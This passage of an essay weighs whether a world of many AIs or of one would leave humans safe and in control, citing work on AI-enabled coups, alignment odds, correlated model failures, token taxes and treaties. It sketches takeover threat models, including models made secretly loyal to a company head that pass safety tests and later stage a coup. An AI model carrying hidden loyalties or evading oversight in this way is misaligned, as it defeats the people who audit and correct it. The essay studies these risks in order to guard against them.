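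Barnett accepts that humans may end up with a tiny share of the universe. He has objected to calling it a catastrophe if AIs own 99.99 percent and humans own the other 0.01 percent but are many orders of magnitude richer than they are now. One of his critics answered that he mainly cared about how the universe's resources would be used, so losing them peacefully would be about as bad as losing them in a violent takeover. Better economic analysis can't settle this disagreement, because they want different things from the future.

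### Which kind of safety would this be?

If Hanson and Barnett are right that AIs would respect human property, people would survive, and those with some savings or a generous government would live very comfortably. Their arguments give much less reason to think people would keep owning most of the wealth, since that depends on how much they save and whether they can tax AIs.

Property and law give hardly any reason to expect human control. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure contracts and property in countries where they can't vote. Governments rarely tax them into ruin, because everyone would lose the gains from trade. Salib and Goldstein use this to suggest that AIs might be content without political rights, but humans could be in the same position in a world that AIs ran. Humans could sue a company that cheated them, and win, with no say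 in what the law was.

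## When would a world of many AIs leave humans in control?

Even if people had no say in how a world of many AIs was run, they would not necessarily do better with a single AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares people to chimpanzees. No one person or institution rules the world, but chimpanzees still have no power over what humans do to it. He thinks the important question is whether humans have been left out, by one AI or by many, so the number of AIs doesn't settle how much danger people are in. (Chimpanzees would presumably be no better off if humans had a world government.)

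### The dangers of a single AI or owner

A single AI could oppress people because its own goals conflict with theirs, or because it obeys an owner who wants to oppress them. Loyal AIs could replace the soldiers and officials that every dictator has needed so far. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, adds that their loyalty might be secret. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced his engineers with obedient AIs. He tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models make their successors secretly loyal to him too, and some of these end up controlling military robots. The robots pass their safety tests and later carry out a coup.

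If the head of an AI company plotted a coup, the government would need experts who don't work for him to discover it. Few outsiders would have the necessary skill if his company had no rivals with similarly advanced AI. Forethought therefore thinks the risk of a coup is significantly higher with one leading project, though still serious with several.

A tyranny backed by AI could also last much longer. Franco ruled Spain until he died in 1975, and Spain held free elections in 1977. If AIs kept pursuing a ruler's goals after his death, his country might never recover this way. A ruler with good intentions could do similar damage by fixing one set of values permanently. If the British Parliament had built a machine in 1800 to enforce its values forever, slavery might still be legal in Jamaica.

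A single ruler also has no rival to correct its mistakes. In 1948, the Soviet government in effect banned genetics. Foreign geneticists carried on, so Soviet biologists had a working science to return to when the ban collapsed in the 1960s. If a world government had made the same mistake, there would have been no foreign geneticists to carry on the work. Dangers like these are the best reason to share Naam's and Barak's preference for a plural world.

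But a single project can have many owners. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government if its AI improved fast enough to leave every rival behind. If a company ran the project, its chief executive might become a dictator. Even if that didn't happen, the largest shareholders would hold power. Forethought would prefer a coalition of democratic countries to run the project under a temporary agreement, with a fixed number of votes for each country. (If votes followed population, a country could outvote the others by creating the most digital citizens.) The project would then be accountable, at least formally, to hundreds of millions of people.

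The coalition would have to keep its promises when nobody could force it to. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a single project's leaders could change its checks and balances, because these would be a matter of policy. Competing companies have to satisfy customers to survive, and they can't remove that check as easily.

Forethought finds an advantage in having one Western project, because Western companies would no longer neglect safety as they race one another. But China might speed up in response and try harder to steal the software. Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a single project would be worse overall because it would concentrate power.

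Trying to create a single dominant AI could be dangerous even if the attempt failed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticizes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent and wanted the United States to build it first. An American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States, and China might start a preventive war before the Americans finished.

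Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is less worried about a single AI, but still finds that people do better with several. He assumes that the AIs don't care about people and want only what people produce. If AIs rule different territories and people can move between them, an AI that takes too much loses its subjects to a rival. If one AI rules everywhere, people can't leave, but a patient AI will still limit what it takes. Suppose people produce 100 a year as long as the AI takes no more than 60, but produce nothing after a year in which it takes everything. By the end of the second year, an AI that takes 60 a year has 120, compared with 100 if it had taken everything in the first year, and people keep 40 a year. If a neighboring AI took only 30, people could move there and keep 70.

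Thompson's worst case is a single AI with no interest in people's future output. Even then, he argues, people could refuse to produce more than they need to live on unless the AI paid in advance. But all of these protections depend on AIs wanting what people make, which they might not if AI workers could make it more cheaply.

### How many AIs have to be aligned?

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, argues tentatively that a world with several superintelligences would be safer than a world with one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, by which they mean sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10 percent chance of being safe. If a large number of AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and they think this would probably be better for people.

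More generally, they say that the chance of a unipolar outcome being safe is roughly the chance that one AI is aligned, while a multipolar outcome can be safe if a "critical mass" of the AIs are aligned. They add that people might have some influence even if most AIs were not aligned, as small states do when they join coalitions. But small states usually have something to offer their allies, and people may have nothing to offer AIs.

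The argument depends heavily on how large the critical mass of aligned AIs has to be. Suppose there are 100 AIs, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned. If five aligned AIs are enough to protect people, the chance of safety is about 98 percent. If it takes 20, the chance is about 0.2 percent, far below the 10 percent chance with one AI.

A smaller example with better odds shows the same thing. The table gives the chance that people are safe with five AIs, when each has a 60 or 40 percent chance of being aligned. Each AI's alignment is independent of the others' except in the last row.

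| What safety requires | 60% each | 40% each |
|---|---|---|
| The only AI is aligned | 60% | 40% |
| At least one of five is aligned | 99% | 92% |
| At least three of five are aligned | 68% | 32% |
| All five are aligned | 8% | 1% |
| Three of five, but all five succeed or fail together | 60% | 40% |

The 68 percent is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five of the AIs are aligned. There are ten ways to choose which three are aligned, each with a probability of 0.6³ × 0.4², or about 3.5 percent, so exactly three are aligned about 35 percent of the time. Exactly four are aligned 26 percent of the time, and all five 8 percent.

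How many aligned AIs people need depends on what a misaligned AI could do. Suppose there are five AIs. If a majority could catch and disarm a misaligned one, three aligned AIs would be enough. If any one AI could release a deadly virus before the others could react, all five would have to be aligned, and people would be much safer with only one AI. Even if three are enough, having five helps only if each is more likely than not to be aligned. If each has a 40 percent chance of being aligned, people are better off with one.

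We have no direct evidence on whether alignment failures would be independent, but other failures of language models are not. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that twelve models wrote to solve 224 problems. When five programs voted on each answer, reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The share was below 30 percent when the same model wrote all the programs. If alignment worked like this, the advantage of five AIs over one would shrink from 8 percentage points to less than 4.

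*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tended to be wrong in the same direction on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Shared failures are not always worse for people. If each of five AIs has a 60 percent chance of being aligned, and people keep control only when all five are, then people have a 60 percent chance of keeping control when the AIs succeed or fail together and only an 8 percent chance when they are independent.

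The calculation leaves out loss of control through competition, which could happen even if every AI were aligned. It also leaves out war, although Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could die as bystanders in a long conflict between AIs. Suppose that three aligned AIs out of five would otherwise be enough to keep humans in control. If war or competition still ended that control in more than about 12 percent of those cases, the overall chance would fall below 60 percent. A single AI would then seem to offer better odds, but 60 percent overstates its chance of leaving humans in control, because an AI that shared people's values might keep them safe while still making every important decision itself.

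Having several AIs also helps humans stay in control only while more than one survives. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a leading AI that attacks its rival as soon as it can. The attack succeeds if it takes less time to prepare than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defense. If the attack takes 30 days to prepare and the defense takes 15, a rival that is 10 days behind is ready on day 25 and survives, but one that is 20 days behind is not ready until day 35, five days after the attack.

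They assume the AIs won't make a deal instead, because the leader could break it later. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to be able to make deals they can't break. If he is right, more of the AIs would survive, but people would have more reason to fear a deal that left them out.

### If every AI obeys somebody

Suppose alignment research succeeds, meaning that every AI does what its owner wants. No AI would then try to take over for its own purposes or conspire against its owner. Owners could trust their AIs to negotiate for them, and boards of directors would get the honest warnings that Christiano hoped for. This would remove much of the danger, including most of what Yudkowsky fears.

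Obedient AIs would not stop their owners from fighting one another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that if several people each had an obedient AI powerful enough to dominate humanity, any of these people could try to subjugate everyone else. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the researcher Seth Herd worries that more and more people will acquire obedient AIs that can improve themselves, until one of these AIs causes a disaster.

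Altman answers this worry by saying that the decent owners would stop Dr. Evil. If each owner has a 1 percent chance of trying to seize power each year, the chance of at least one attempt within ten years is about 10 percent with one owner and about 63 percent with ten. If nobody could resist a single owner, having ten would be safer only if the others stopped more than about nine attempts in ten. That might be easy if defense is quicker than attack and very hard otherwise.

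Competition could still gradually push people out, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the more general point that success at one level of organization does not guarantee success at the next. But owners of obedient AIs could at least stop people from being pushed out, if they could agree to do so.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) suggests that AIs serving different people might cooperate, because conflict could be disastrous for the people they serve. They might even negotiate a single set of goals. This is encouraging for people whose AIs take part in the negotiations, but most people might not own an AI at all. They would depend on the owners' kindness, which might keep them comfortable but would not give them control.

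### Giving everyone a share

One response is to spread ownership of AI, or of the computing power it needs, across the whole population. Humans would then keep something the powerful need. If ordinary people together owned 30 percent of the world's data centers and could refuse to rent them out, AI companies would have a good reason to listen to them. Renting access to AI would protect people much less, because the provider could cut them off.

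Governments would have to hand out the shares, and courts would have to protect them. Someone would also have to be able to shut down a data center when its owners asked, even if AIs ran and guarded it. The main objection is that the shares might not stay spread out, or might not give their owners any control even if they did. In 1992, Russia began giving citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry, partly through other deals with the government.

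A government could forbid people to sell their shares in AI. Alaskans can't sell their claim on the state's oil fund, which pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend. But they don't run the fund, and in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half. Their control came from being able to vote against him at the next election, not from their claim on the fund. For shares in AI to give people control, the shares would need to carry voting rights that people could use together, and people would need AI advisers they could trust to explain what they were voting on.

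### Taxing AI while voters can still insist on it

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a "token tax". AI companies would pay the government a percentage of their sales of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. The cloud companies that run the models would check the number of tokens. If they couldn't verify it, they would assume typical usage, and as a last resort they would inspect the AI company's system from the inside. The money would go to the country where people used the AI, so Bangladesh could collect tax on a model that ran in California.

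Governments will need new taxes if wages become a small part of the economy. Irwin and colleagues take a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that labor taxes can raise, as a share of total output:

> (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable labor responds to taxes. If ε is 0.5, for example, the maximum is 46 percent when capital gets 40 percent of income, but less than 10 percent when capital gets 90 percent.

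Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the token tax before they lose their reasons to look after citizens, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model. The tax would make it more likely that law and property protect people who have nothing left to offer. Cloud companies and tax offices would enforce it at first, but in the long run voters would need to be able to remove a government that stopped sharing the money.

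Irwin and colleagues consider the objections that the tax might discourage innovation and that the countries with the leading AI companies might block it. A bigger problem is that they would tax only final customers, to avoid discouraging investment. The firms in Critch's Production Web trade mostly with one another, so they would pay very little. Irwin and colleagues say they are considering only a period when people still do most of the consuming.

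They also claim that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong. But a government funded by token taxes might, like Oman's, look after its citizens without giving them much control.

### Legal checks on states, firms and AIs

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose a version of Madison's system with four parties: people, the state, enterprises and AI. They think the law is wrong to treat the most advanced AI systems as products or infrastructure, since these already make important decisions about loans and jobs. They want legislators to work out which party holds each kind of power, such as economic power or power over what people know, and to make the four check one another. They don't claim that AIs are conscious or should count as persons.

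Forethought suggests more specifically that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that nobody command enough of it to stage a coup. It also suggests that developers train AIs to obey the law and that independent auditors check them for secret loyalties. These rules would support the premise about law. They would also make it harder for AIs to act together, as long as the suppliers' AIs don't share faults.

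The main objection to these checks is that courts and legislatures would have to enforce them. If a court rules against a president whose AIs run the police and the army, somebody independent of him has to carry out the ruling. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal relies on liberal democratic institutions, so it can't explain what would preserve them. Splitting the army's robots among several suppliers may not be enough either. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in.

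Even so, these checks may be easier to adopt than the other proposals, because a president who doesn't know who will hold office next has a selfish reason to support them. The checks might also prevent a coup even if they could be broken, since many leaders would only consider seizing power if they saw a clear opportunity.

### Agreements to limit competition

None of these measures stops a company or country from falling behind if it keeps humans in charge while its rivals don't. Rivals could agree to limit how fast they develop AI, or to keep people in charge of certain decisions. Such an agreement would keep competition itself from pushing humans out. Within a country, the government could enforce the limits on every company at once, though it would probably have to exempt the agreement from antitrust law. Between countries, each side would need inspectors it trusted in the other's data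 centers.

The main objection is that somebody will cheat, leave, or compete in ways the agreement doesn't cover. In 1922, the leading naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. The limits held for more than a decade, but the navies built more cruisers instead, and in 1934 Japan announced it would withdraw. Inspectors can count data centers about as easily as battleships, but it is much harder to tell what the chips inside are doing. A country that secretly broke an AI agreement might also gain a decisive lead before the others noticed.

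An enforcer strong enough to prevent this could become a singleton itself. Countries could reduce the danger by giving it one narrow job. For example, an agency might have the right to inspect and close data centers but no advanced AI or army of its own. But it would then depend on its members to act against a powerful country that refused to comply, and they might be unwilling.
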